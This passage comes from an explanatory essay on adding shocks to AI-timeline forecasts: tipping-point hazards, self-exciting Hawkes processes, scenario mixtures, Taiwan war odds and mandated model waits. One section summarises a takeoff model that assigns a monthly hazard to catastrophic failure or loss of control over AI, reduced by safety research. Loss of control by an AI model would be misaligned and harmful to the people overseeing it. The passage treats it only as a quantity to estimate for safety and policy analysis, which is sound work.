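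Together, the eight tipping points raise the expected social cost of carbon by 24.5%, from about $52 to $65 per ton of carbon dioxide. The median increase is lower, at 18.8%, because a few very bad runs pull up the average. Two of the eight lower the cost, including a slowdown of Atlantic Ocean currents, which spares some countries part of their warming. When Dietz and colleagues also varied the scenarios and parameters, the average increase was 42.8%, with a 95% interval from −0.3% to 186%.

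Keen, Lenton and colleagues, in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, found these damages implausibly small, singling out the estimate that tipping points would lower consumption by 1.4% at 6°C of warming, a temperature the Earth last experienced about 40 million years ago. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, answered that the 1.4% comes on top of the much larger damage from warming itself. They agreed that their own figures are probably too low, because the literature still omits some tipping points, some links between them and some of their effects.

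They also noted uncertainty about whether climate damage reduces the level of output or its growth rate, which resembles the difference between a level shock and a lasting slowdown in AI. Their main estimate splits the damage evenly between the two. If all of it reduces growth, tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by 87%, and the cost itself runs to thousands of dollars.

### A hazard that depends on the state of AI

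A forecaster can copy the state-dependent hazard directly. Let x be any quantity that the simulation tracks, such as effective compute, and h(x) the hazard rate at that value. The chance of getting through t years without an event is:

e^(−H), where H = ∫₀ᵗ h(x(u)) du

H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard summed over the whole run. If the hazard is a constant h, H equals ht and the formula is the one for a Poisson process.

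Suppose the annual hazard of a government-imposed pause is zero today and rises by 2.5 percentage points with each fourfold increase in effective compute. In the illustrative forecast, effective compute quadruples every year, so the hazard after u years is 0.025u and the cumulative hazard H over t years is 0.0125t². The median run takes 4 years, so H is 0.2 and the chance of a pause is 18%. A constant hazard of 5% a year gives the same chance over those 4 years.

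The hazard could also depend on how far a variable moves beyond the range it has already reached, as in Lemoine and Traeger's model. For instance, a pause might follow an accident with a new and more capable system, so the risk would arise only when capability advances. To compare this hazard with the other two, let H total 0.2 between today's capability and the milestone, however long the run takes. The last three rows of the table assume that each pause stops growth for two years and that no second pause begins during the first.

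| | Constant 5% a year | Rises with effective compute | Depends on progress towards the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause, 1.6-year run | 8% | 3% | 18% |
| Chance of a pause, 4-year run | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of a pause, 10-year run | 39% | 71% | 18% |
| Delay to the 10th percentile | 2 weeks | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| Delay to the median | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Delay to the 90th percentile | 14 months | 32 months | 7 months |

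The three hazards have the same effect on the median run but very different effects on the tails. A hazard that rises with effective compute hardly affects early arrivals but more than doubles the delay to the 90th percentile. One that depends on progress towards the milestone affects early arrivals most, because a fast run has to make the same progress as a slow one.

The only change to the week-by-week simulation used for jump-diffusions is to recalculate the hazard, h, from the current state before each random draw. A hazard calculated in advance from the base path would miss the effect of a pause, because a pause that stops the growth of effective compute also stops the hazard from rising.

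### A change that never reverses

In a regime-switching model, a stall ends at some exit rate, and tipping is the case where that rate is zero. Suppose the median run takes 4 years, and a split in the world's chip industry permanently halves the growth rate after 2 years. The remaining 2 years of progress then take 4, so the milestone arrives after 6 years. With the same split, a run that would have taken 10 years takes 18.

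The change can also be gradual, as in the model by Cai and colleagues. If growth falls steadily to half speed over two years, the median run makes a year and a half of normal progress during the decline. The last half-year of progress takes a year at half speed, so the milestone arrives after 5 years. Modeling the same decline as sudden would double the delay.

Permanent changes can also be favourable. AI research might become self-sustaining at some unknown level of capability and then stay on a faster path. Many takeoff models already include this feedback loop in the base path, so a modeller who adds it as a tipping event should first remove it from there.

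### Learning from survival

With a Jeffreys prior and a constant hazard, fifteen years without an interruption gave an 11% chance of one in the next four years. If the hazard rises as AI becomes more capable, the early years are weaker evidence, because an interruption was less likely then anyway. The same Bayesian formula works if the modeller replaces years with exposure weighted by the hazard.

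Suppose the hazard started at zero 15 years ago and has risen in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which grew at a steady rate. Adding up the hazard over time gives 15²/2 = 112.5 units of past exposure. The next four years add (19² − 15²)/2 = 68 units, so the chance of at least one interruption is:

1 − (112.5/180.5)^0.5 ≈ 21%

This is nearly twice the estimate for a constant hazard, from the same record. If the hazard is instead proportional to effective compute itself, and compute has always grown fourfold a year, the next four years contain 255 times as much exposure as the whole past, and the chance rises to about 94%. A record without interruptions provides almost no evidence about a hazard that grows so fast.

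This is less of a problem for climate modellers because temperature changes by only a few degrees over a century, and different curves stay fairly close together over that range. But effective compute in the illustrative forecast grows 256-fold in four years. Unless a forecaster has a good reason to choose a particular curve, it is worth showing results for both a constant hazard and one that rises with the logarithm of effective compute, since both are more defensible than a hazard that rises with compute itself.

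### How far the analogy holds

Climate hazards are based partly on physics. Scientists can study how ice responds to heat and ask many experts how likely tipping is at a given temperature. Even so, Cai and colleagues describe their hazard as roughly the average of the opinions in the literature. For AI, it isn't even clear which quantity should replace temperature. A ban might depend on what AI systems can do or how many jobs they have replaced, which could rise at very different speeds, or it might depend on a single accident.

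Forecasters also can't take event probabilities from a model that chooses the best policy. In the tipping simulations by Cai and colleagues, there is a 75% chance that tipping does not begin before 2150. But in those simulations, an imaginary planner sets policy for the whole world and cuts emissions enough for warming to peak at about 2°C. A real government might do much less, so an AI forecast has to predict how governments and companies will respond to danger rather than how they should respond.

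*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an integrated assessment model of AI automation. Investment increases effective compute, effective compute automates a growing share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model contains no random shocks, although users can choose to limit the size of training runs or make it costlier to expand compute. In the basic version, a planner foresees the whole path.

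An optional extension makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go. The planner considers several curves relating training compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate. The curves are identical at first, but all except one flatten before reaching full automation. As compute grows, the planner rules out each curve that no longer fits the automation observed and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%. For example, if four equally likely curves level off at 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of tasks, only two remain once automation passes 60%, and the probability of full automation has risen from 25% to 50%.

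This is learning from survival, but the event the planner fears cannot happen, because the true curve in *GATE* always reaches full automation. Uncertainty can therefore only make the planner invest more cautiously. To include a permanent technical stall, a forecaster could keep the same set of curves and draw the true one at random in each run.

### State and step hazards in a takeoff model

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts hazards directly into a model of takeoff. The event is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, and its hazard rate each month is:

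[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI, the system that matches top human experts. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of having AI of that capability in use. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger from each unit of new capability, which arises because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and the step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed.

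State hazard is like the tipping hazard in Cai and colleagues' model, which persists for as long as the world stays warm. Step hazard is closer to Lemoine and Traeger's threshold, which only further warming can cross. If AI development pauses, step hazard stops, while state hazard continues but falls as safety research progresses.

At full speed, Gan's takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39, which the model divides equally between state and step hazard. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which the takeoff covers in only the last 3 months.

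Now suppose that development takes twice as long and that the extra time brings no safety knowledge. State hazard doubles from 0.69 to 1.39 and step hazard stays at 0.69, so the chance of catastrophe rises to:

1 − e^(−2.08) ≈ 88%

With safety learning, the result can reverse. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the chance of catastrophe is 75% when companies race at full speed and about 4% under a common rule that stretches takeoff to 69 months. The size of this drop depends on how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. Gan sets that rate to make the model match another judgement in the same worked example, a 40% chance of catastrophe under government safety rules. No data on real safety research support that rate.

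Gan's hazards generate catastrophes, not delays, so a forecaster must decide how a catastrophe changes the arrival date. Some runs might never reach TED-AI, while in others an uncontrolled AI might reach it sooner. Dropping these runs would make the forecast conditional on no catastrophe. The same two terms are easier to apply to events that interrupt progress. A hazard per month fits a war over Taiwan, which could start in any month, whatever AI companies are doing. A hazard per unit of capability fits a ban after an accident with a newly trained model.

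## Allowing one shock to set off others

A war over Taiwan could bring sanctions, a chip shortage and a financial crisis within weeks. If these three consequences were independent events, each with a 3% chance of happening in a given year, all three would happen in the same year only about once in 40,000 years. In Wachter's disaster model, the hazard rate changes over time, so some periods are more dangerous than others, but a disaster does not make another more likely. To represent a war that causes a financial crisis, a modeller needs a hazard rate that rises in response to shocks.

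### The Hawkes process

The statistician Alan Hawkes described such a process in 1971. It has a constant background rate, h₀, and every shock adds a temporary increase to it:

h(t) = h₀ + nκ × (sum of e^(−κ(t − tᵢ)) over all past shocks)

Here tᵢ is the date of a past shock. Each shock immediately raises the hazard rate by nκ, and the increase then fades at rate κ. The increase adds up to n over time. This is the branching ratio, the average number of further shocks that one shock directly triggers.

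Suppose h₀ is 5% a year, n is 0.5 and κ is 2, so that triggered shocks follow after six months on average. A shock raises the hazard rate from 5% to 105% a year. (The rate can exceed 100% because it is the average number of shocks there would be if it lasted a full year.) If no other shock occurs, the rate falls to 42% after six months and 7% after two years. The chance of another shock within a year of the first is 38%, compared with 5% without the first shock.

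*Hawkes Processes* (2015) compares the process to a country's population, in which some people immigrate and others are born there. Background shocks are the immigrants, and each shock may have "children", which may have children of their own. One background shock leads to n shocks in the next generation, n² in the one after that, and so on, so the whole family has an average size of:

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

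The long-run rate of shocks, h̄, follows from the same idea. Every shock is either a background shock or the child of an earlier one, so h̄ = h₀ + nh̄, which gives:

h̄ = h₀/(1 − n)

This requires n to be below 1. If n is above 1, each generation is larger than the last on average, and a single shock can set off an endless chain. Filimonov and Sornette (2013) point out in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that, with a constant background rate, n is also the share of all shocks that other shocks triggered.

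In the week-by-week simulation used for jump-diffusions, the modeller only has to track the current hazard rate. Each week, its excess over h₀ shrinks by the factor e^(−κ/52), and each new shock adds nκ.

### The same shocks in fewer histories

Suppose shocks come at a long-run rate of 0.1 a year. If they are independent, the chance of none in 10 years is e^(−1), or 37%. If n is 0.5, the background rate is only 0.05 a year, because earlier shocks trigger the other half. A decade that begins with no recent shock will then have none unless a background shock occurs, so the chance of none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The long-run number of shocks is the same, but they are concentrated in fewer histories. About 61% of background shocks trigger nothing, while 8% lead to families of five or more shocks.

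The table applies both versions to the illustrative forecast. It assumes that each shock stops growth for a year, that the halts run one after another, and that all triggered shocks strike before growth restarts. As in earlier examples, no new background shock begins during a halt.

| | Independent shocks | Branching ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-year run arrives on time | 67% | 82% |
| 4-year run is 1 or 2 years late | 32% | 14% |
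| 4-year run is at least 3 years late | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Average delay to the 4-year run | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Share of all runs that arrive on time | 64% | 79% |
| Delay to the 10th percentile | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| Delay to the median | 5 months | 3 months |
| Delay to the 90th percentile | 13 months | 15 months |

Clustering makes a delay of three years or more almost six times as likely for the 4-year run, but it moves the forecast's 90th percentile by only two months. Most late arrivals in this forecast happen because the milestone requires a lot of effective compute, regardless of shocks. The chance of waiting more than 20 years is 1.2% without shocks, 1.8% with independent shocks and 2.0% with clustered ones. Clustering matters more for estimating how badly a project that is on track could be delayed.

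The average delay of 4.8 months to the 4-year run assumes that halts run one after another. If a blockade and a financial crisis stopped growth for the same year, they would delay it by one year in total instead of two. With complete overlap, the average delay would fall to 2.4 months, so clustering would make the forecast earlier on average. But a crisis might also lengthen the shortage by leaving nobody willing to pay for a new chip factory. By contrast, two 30% losses of stock cause twice the delay of one, however close together they come.

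A forecast made in the middle of a crisis shouldn't use the 61% figure. Immediately after a shock, the chance of going ten years without another is e^(−0.5 − 0.5), or 37%, the same as for independent shocks.

### Shocks of different kinds

A war is more likely to cause a chip shortage than a chip shortage is to cause a war. In a mutually exciting process, each kind of shock has its own background rate, and each pair has its own branching ratio in each direction. Suppose wars come at 1% a year, while supply failures and financial crises each have a background rate of 3%. A war triggers 0.6 supply failures and 0.5 crises on average, and a supply failure triggers 0.2 crises. The long-run rates are then:

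- **Wars:** 1%
- **Supply failures:** 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 3.6%
- **Financial crises:** 3% + 0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 3.6% ≈ 4.2%

These ratios are made up, but economists have estimated real ones for stock markets. *Modeling Financial Contagion Using Mutually Exciting Jump Processes* (Aït-Sahalia, Cacho-Diaz and Laeven, 2010) replaces the independent jumps in Merton's equation with jumps that raise the chance of more jumps, both in the same market and in others. Independent jumps would hardly ever cluster as they did in late 2008, when the US market moved by more than 5% on eight days within two months. It had done so on only sixteen other days since the Second World War.

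They fitted the model to daily share indices for the United States paired with each of five other markets or regions, using data from 1980 or 1988 to 2008. In the pairing with Britain, a US jump raises the US hazard rate by 17.1 a year and the British rate by 13.1, and both increases fade at a rate of 20.3 a year. Dividing each increase by 20.3 gives the branching ratios. A US jump directly triggers about 0.84 more US jumps and 0.65 British ones, with an average lag of 18 days. A British jump triggers only 0.06 US jumps, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each market's background rate is 0.4 jumps a year, but the long-run US rate is 4.6.

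The journal version, *Modeling financial contagion using mutually exciting jump processes* (2015), also finds that jumps trigger further jumps within every market and that the US usually influences other markets more than they influence it. The individual estimates are much less certain. The fading speed has a standard error of 9.3, so its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 39. In the 2010 estimates, the effect of US jumps on Japan and Latin America was not statistically significant.

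Conflict data give lower ratios. Lambe, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process*, studied terror attacks on both sides of the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan from January 2018 to June 2021. On average, an attack in the Afghan provinces of Kabul and Nangarhar triggered 0.24 more attacks there and 0.15 in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. An attack in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa triggered 0.08 more there and 0.44 (standard error 0.17) across the border. Triggered attacks came within hours in the same region but took about a month across the border. Together, the four ratios mean that each generation of attacks is eventually about 0.42 times the size of the last.

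Neither set of ratios can go directly into an AI forecast, because a stock market can react to news in minutes, while a chip shortage takes months to slow the growth of compute. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues' list of what started the large US market falls is more useful. They sorted 63 days with falls of more than 3% into 23 groups and read press reports on each group. Conflict or terrorism started three of the groups: the Gulf crisis of August 1990, the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq war in March 2003. This supports a link from conflict to financial trouble, but it doesn't show how often conflicts leave markets calm, because the list includes only falls.

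### Contagion, common causes and changing rates

Shocks can cluster without one causing another. Rising tension between the United States and China could lead separately to export bans and to an attack on Taiwan. Or the hazard rate might be higher worldwide for a decade, with no link between individual shocks. Either of these, like one shock setting off another, would produce quiet periods interrupted by bursts of shocks.

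Filimonov and Sornette showed that fitting a Hawkes model can make changes in the background rate look like events triggering other events. They simulated independent events whose rate changed from one period to the next, so the true branching ratio was zero. A Hawkes model with a constant background rate gave an estimate close to 1. In another test, they joined two series that both had a true ratio of 0.5 but had background rates that differed by 40%. The estimate was 0.9. They were disputing a claim that financial markets constantly operate close to a ratio of 1. Later work that let the background rate vary rejected that claim, according to *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024).

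Letting the background rate vary solves only part of the problem, because a rate that follows the data too closely absorbs real contagion and pushes the estimated ratio towards zero. Lambe and colleagues let their background rates change gradually, which makes their ratios more credible, but they chose the dates of the changes by looking at the data. *Modeling and Estimation for Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Models of Terrorist Activity* (2017) shows that different models of the underlying conditions can lead to different conclusions about whether attacks trigger one another.

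*Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2026) proves that when two series respond differently to the same hidden signal, events in one can appear to trigger events in the other. For example, if diplomatic tension leads to export bans within weeks and military action within months, the bans will seem to cause the fighting.

Confusing these explanations may not affect a predicted arrival date much at first. Under any of them, a new shock should raise the forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate, either because it triggers others or because it is evidence that the rate was already high. The forecasts differ more after a long quiet spell. In a Hawkes process, the hazard rate settles at h₀ and further quiet does not lower it, but if the hazard rate itself drifts, each quiet year is evidence that it has fallen. The cause also matters for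 policy, since financial safeguards could stop a war from causing a banking crisis but would not reduce the tension behind the war.

### Evidence that separates them

Research on corporate bankruptcies shows that testing for contagion requires accounting for shared risk factors, including unmeasured ones. Das, Duffie and colleagues, in *Common Failings*, tested whether measured risk factors could explain why US companies defaulted in clusters between 1979 and 2004. Those factors explained only part of the clustering. The rest could have come from contagion or from a shared factor that nobody had measured. Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, also allowed for hidden factors and still found strong evidence of contagion.

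Testing whether one shock sets off others requires exact dates. Mori (2026) compared models of annual default totals, and a model with a common factor and no contagion fitted best overall when years were treated as independent. But annual totals don't show which of two companies failed first in the same year. A yearly list of AI disruptions would have the same weakness.

When there are few events, records of how each one happened are more useful than a fitted curve. Forecasters may learn from a sanctions order which invasion prompted it, or from a chip maker's accounts which blocked shipment stopped production. Accidents such as earthquakes also help, because diplomatic tension doesn't cause them. If an earthquake closes a chip factory and lenders fail as a result, a common political cause can't explain both events.

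### Compound shocks for thin data

AI's own record is not enough to determine the branching ratio, n. At a long-run rate of 0.1 shocks a year, the chance of 15 years without an interruption is 22% if shocks are independent and 47% if n is 0.5. A record without interruptions therefore favours clustering by only about two to one, and it provides no evidence about how many shocks would follow the first. The Jeffreys estimate from such a record, 3.3% a year, is for the background rate. If n were 0.5, the long-run rate would be twice as high.

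A simpler approach is to define a few compound shocks by hand. Each has a starting rate, a delay if the trouble stays contained, and a longer delay if it spreads. These figures are illustrative:

| First event | Starts per year | Delay if contained | Chance it spreads | Delay if it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War that blocks chip exports | 1% | 24 months | 50% | 36 months |
| Financial crisis | 3% | 6 months | 20% | 12 months |
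| National ban on large training runs | 1% | 12 months | 25% | 30 months |

Compound shocks are independent of one another, so an ordinary Poisson simulation can handle them. They start at a combined rate of 5% a year and delay the 4-year run by about 2.7 months on average. Each delay covers a whole episode, so the modeller decides once how much the halts overlap and doesn't need to estimate n or κ.

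If two kinds of shock share a cause but neither triggers the other, the modeller can add a common event that sets off both. Suppose supply failures and financial crises each occur at a rate of 4% a year. If they are independent, the chance that both happen in the same year is 0.15%. If a quarter of each come from the common event, the chance is 1.1%.

Compound shocks can't represent a long chain of shocks that nobody thought to list, and their probabilities are judgements. The data behind those judgements may already include knock-on damage. The losses in Barro's data, for example, cover whole wars, so adding triggered shocks to them would count some of the damage twice.

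## Combining named scenarios into one distribution

A forecaster who lists compound shocks by hand is already describing scenarios. They can then give each scenario its own distribution of arrival dates and combine these into a single distribution, called a mixture, without simulating the events inside any scenario. A mixture suits threats that people can name and argue about, such as a war over Taiwan or a law that slows AI research.

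### Building a mixture

1. List scenarios so that exactly one of them will happen. One should be the base path, in which nothing on the list occurs.
2. Give each scenario a probability, or weight, w. The weights must add up to 100%.
3. Give each scenario a distribution of arrival dates. For a disruption, this can be the base path shifted later by the expected delay.
4. For every date t, add up the chances of arrival by then:

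P(arrival by t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

Here F₁(t) is the chance of arrival by t if scenario 1 happens. In a simulation, the modeller picks a scenario at random according to the weights and then draws a date from that scenario's distribution. This gives a full range of dates, unlike multiplying the chances of avoiding derailment.

If scenario i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the mixture's mean is μ, the mixture's variance is:

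(sum of wᵢσᵢ²) + (sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²)

The variance of the combined distribution has two parts, one from the uncertainty within the scenarios and one from the distance between them. In the illustrative forecast, the variance without shocks is 17.8. Giving a 20% weight to a 3-year delay adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 3² = 1.44, so the standard deviation rises only from 4.2 to 4.4 years.

A mixture can also have two peaks. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 2 years, with a standard deviation of 6 months, but sees a 20% chance of a 3-year delay. The milestone then has about an 8% chance of arriving between 4.75 and 5.25 years from now, but only a 0.5% chance of arriving between 3.5 and 4 years from now. Readers can't see this gap if the forecast is reported only as a median. A mixture of two equally weighted bell curves of the same width has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard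 deviations apart. The illustrative forecast is so wide that a 3-year delay adds only a barely visible bump.

The best-known mixture in AI forecasting is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors. Cotra weighted six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, most of them based on a quantity from biology. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations, and the evolution anchor is the computation performed over the whole of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10^41. Cotra gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 10% to evolution, 10% to the genome, and 20%, 30% and 15% to neural networks that learn from short, medium and long tasks. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of the six was enough. Combined with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms, the mixture gave a median date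 of about 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 two years later. These scenarios describe how hard the problem is and contain no shocks, but scenarios with shocks can be combined in the same way. Readers who disagreed with a weight could put in their own.

### Averaging several forecasters

Different people will give the same scenario different probabilities. The simplest way to pool these probabilities is to average them. The main alternative is to average the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back into a probability.

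Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds give nearly the same result unless someone gives an extreme estimate. Estimates of 10% and 22% average to 16% using probabilities and 15% using log odds. Estimates of 0.1% and 30% average to 15% and 2%, respectively. Averaging log odds gives a very confident forecaster a lot of influence, and a single estimate of 0% makes the pooled estimate 0% too.

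An advantage of averaging log odds is that forecasters get the same result whether they pool before or after updating on the same new evidence, as long as they agree on how strongly it points one way. Averaging probabilities doesn't have this property, but it is the right calculation if one forecaster is correct and nobody knows which.

The choice of averaging method matters more for whole distributions of dates. If one forecaster is confident of arrival in about 2 years and another in about 10, averaging their probabilities keeps both peaks. Averaging the log odds of arrival by each date gives one peak at about 6 years, which both forecasters consider very unlikely. It therefore seems best to pool opinions about a single event, such as an invasion, by whichever method the forecaster prefers, but always to combine scenarios by adding probabilities.

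### The chance of a war over Taiwan

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post from late 2025, argues that AI forecasts mostly ignore the risk of a war over Taiwan or assume that any such war would be about AI. It notes that the AI Futures Project's adjusted forecasts did not mention a conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) supports the idea that war could start for other reasons, since Beijing wanted Taiwan long before AI chips mattered. However, a sudden leap in AI could still change Beijing's plans.

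The post quoted prices of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030 from Manifold, where people bet play money. A later copy of Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* shows 32%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for 2028 on a question from casens (2022), *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, was 10% in November 2025. Forecasts on a related question were 40% for a full-scale blockade before 2030 and 70% for one before 2035. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks the price on Polymarket, where people bet real money. That price was 13% in late July 2026.

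These figures cover different periods, so it helps to convert each into a constant hazard rate, −ln(1 − p) divided by the number of years:

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, late 2025 | Invasion by end of 2027 | 22% | About 12% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Invasion by 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Polymarket, July 2026 | Invasion by end of 2027 | 13% | 10% |
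| Manifold, 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 32% | 10–13% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |

Most of the drop from 22% to 13% could have happened without any fall in the underlying rate, because the passage of time alone would have lowered 22% to about 15%. The questions also differ. Polymarket counts an offensive against any inhabited island that Taiwan governs, so a Chinese attack on a small island near China's coast would settle the bet even if no chip factory stopped production.

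Expert surveys are harder to use. In *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), 70% of 447 respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That 70% is a share of respondents and can't be read as the probability of an attempt. If those respondents thought the chance was 55% and everyone else thought it was 30%, the average probability would be 47.5%. In *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), 41% of 79 American experts saw a higher risk of a US–China war over Taiwan in the next three years than a year earlier, and 24% saw a lower one. Their answers show whether they thought the risk had risen or fallen, but not how likely they thought a war was.

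The risk may also change over time. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), American officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely, partly because China's military preparations are delayed and partly because Beijing is waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election. China might consider force afterwards if the pro-independence party wins again.

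For the illustrative forecast, suppose invasions have a hazard rate of 10% a year and slightly more than half of them would cut off chip supplies for a long time. The hazard rate for invasions that cause a long cutoff is then about 5.6% a year, which gives a 20% chance of one within 4 years.

### How long the delay would last

The same post links to two estimates of the damage. One report estimates that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chip maker. In a more pessimistic discussion, world microprocessor production falls to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

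Both figures are shortage lengths, not delays to an AI milestone. A 20-month shortage causes a 20-month delay only if effective compute stops growing. If better algorithms keep it growing at half its normal speed, the delay is 10 months. At half speed, a run with 2 years of normal progress left would reach the milestone only 2 years late, even if the shortage lasted 15 years. The delay would be the full 15 years only if algorithms also stalled, or if chips wore out fast enough to cancel the gains from better algorithms.

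Giving 90% to a 20-month delay and 10% to a 15-year delay produces an average of 3 years:

0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.0

The date of the war matters too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, and new American factories are unlikely to make a difference soon. They might by the mid-2030s, so a late war could cause a shorter delay than an early one. A more detailed mixture would include separate scenarios for early and late wars.

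### What the war does to the forecast

The simplest calculation gives every run a 20% chance of a 3-year delay. The combined cumulative distribution is 0.8F(t) + 0.2F(t − 3), where F is the smooth forecast's cumulative distribution. The median moves from 4.0 years to about 4.75, and the 90th percentile moves from 10 years to about 10.8.

But the weight should be the chance of war before arrival, so a flat 20% is right only for a run that would take 4 years. At 5.6% a year, the chance is 9% for a 1.6-year run and 43% for a 10-year run. The table compares the two calculations and shows the effect of dividing the flat 20% between the short and the long delay.

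| | No war | Flat 20%, 3-year delay | 5.6% a year, 3-year delay | Flat 20%, 20 months or 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.60 years | 1.76 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Median | 4.00 years | 4.74 | 4.56 | 4.43 |
| 90th percentile | 10.0 years | 10.8 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| Chance of more than 20 years | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The flat weight overstates the delay to early arrivals and understates the delay to the 90th percentile by about half. Replacing the 3-year delay with its two components makes the median earlier, since most wars now delay arrival by only 20 months, but it raises the chance of a very late arrival. The 15-year outcome has a weight of 2%, but without it the war would add only about a tenth as much variance.

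If the American officials are right, even 9% is too high for the fastest runs. Suppose the rate is 2% a year until early 2028 and then rises enough to keep the 4-year total at 20%. The chance of war before arrival falls to 5–6% for the 1.6-year run and rises to 47% for the 10-year run.

### A mandated wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a much milder disruption. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes a pause but wants the law to make companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

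Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each frontier model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate self-improving AI from a dangerous level of capability. Six such waits would total 84 days, but research would continue during them because staff could keep using the previous model.

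Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran these proposals through the AI Futures Model. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

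The first row rests on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In the model, postponing a single large training run by 6 weeks while other research continues causes a delay of only 2 or 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay depends more on how much of the research a rule stops than on how many days the rule lasts.

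To add the wait to the Taiwan example, suppose it has a 30% chance of becoming law soon and would delay the milestone by 2 months. War and the wait could both happen, so there are now four scenarios. If the two events are independent, the weights are 56% for neither, 14% for war alone, 24% for the wait alone and 6% for both. Adding the wait moves the median later by less than 3 weeks. The events probably aren't independent, because a government at war might suspend the rule, but the delay is too short for this to matter. The possibility that an agency uses its power to extend the wait to a year would need a separate scenario with its own weight. Once a wait becomes law, it belongs in the base path.

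### Overlaps, vivid stories and missing scenarios

The procedure requires mutually exclusive scenarios, but real threats usually overlap. Late in 2025, a forecaster could have found a 37% chance of invasion and a 40% chance of blockade, both before 2030, and added them to get a 77% chance of conflict. That sum counts a blockade that leads to an invasion twice. In another survey by Lin, Hart and colleagues, a third of the experts from Taiwan worried that a blockade would probably escalate into an invasion. The share of experts who worry about escalation is not its probability, but if a third of blockades did escalate, the exclusive weights would be 27% for a blockade alone, 13% for a blockade followed by an invasion and 24% for an invasion without a blockade, for a total of 64%. The surveyed experts thought the most likely form of pressure was a quarantine run by law enforcement, which is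 milder than a blockade and might let chips through.

People also tend to overestimate the chance of a scenario they can picture. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as described. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* collects earlier predictions, including an American admiral's warning in 2022 that the window for an invasion might open that year or the next. Another admiral said in 2021 that the threat would become manifest within six years, by 2027. Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that this date has led many observers to overstate the danger. A forecaster can guard against overrating vivid scenarios by first estimating the chance of any war, then the share of wars that would stop chip exports.

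The opposite mistake is to leave no weight for events that nobody listed. Cotra reserved 10% for them. Doing the same in the Taiwan example, with an assumed 2-year delay from unlisted events, moves the median from 4.74 to 4.97 years. Nobody can justify the 10% precisely, but leaving it out means assuming that unlisted events have zero probability.

### Scenario sets without probabilities

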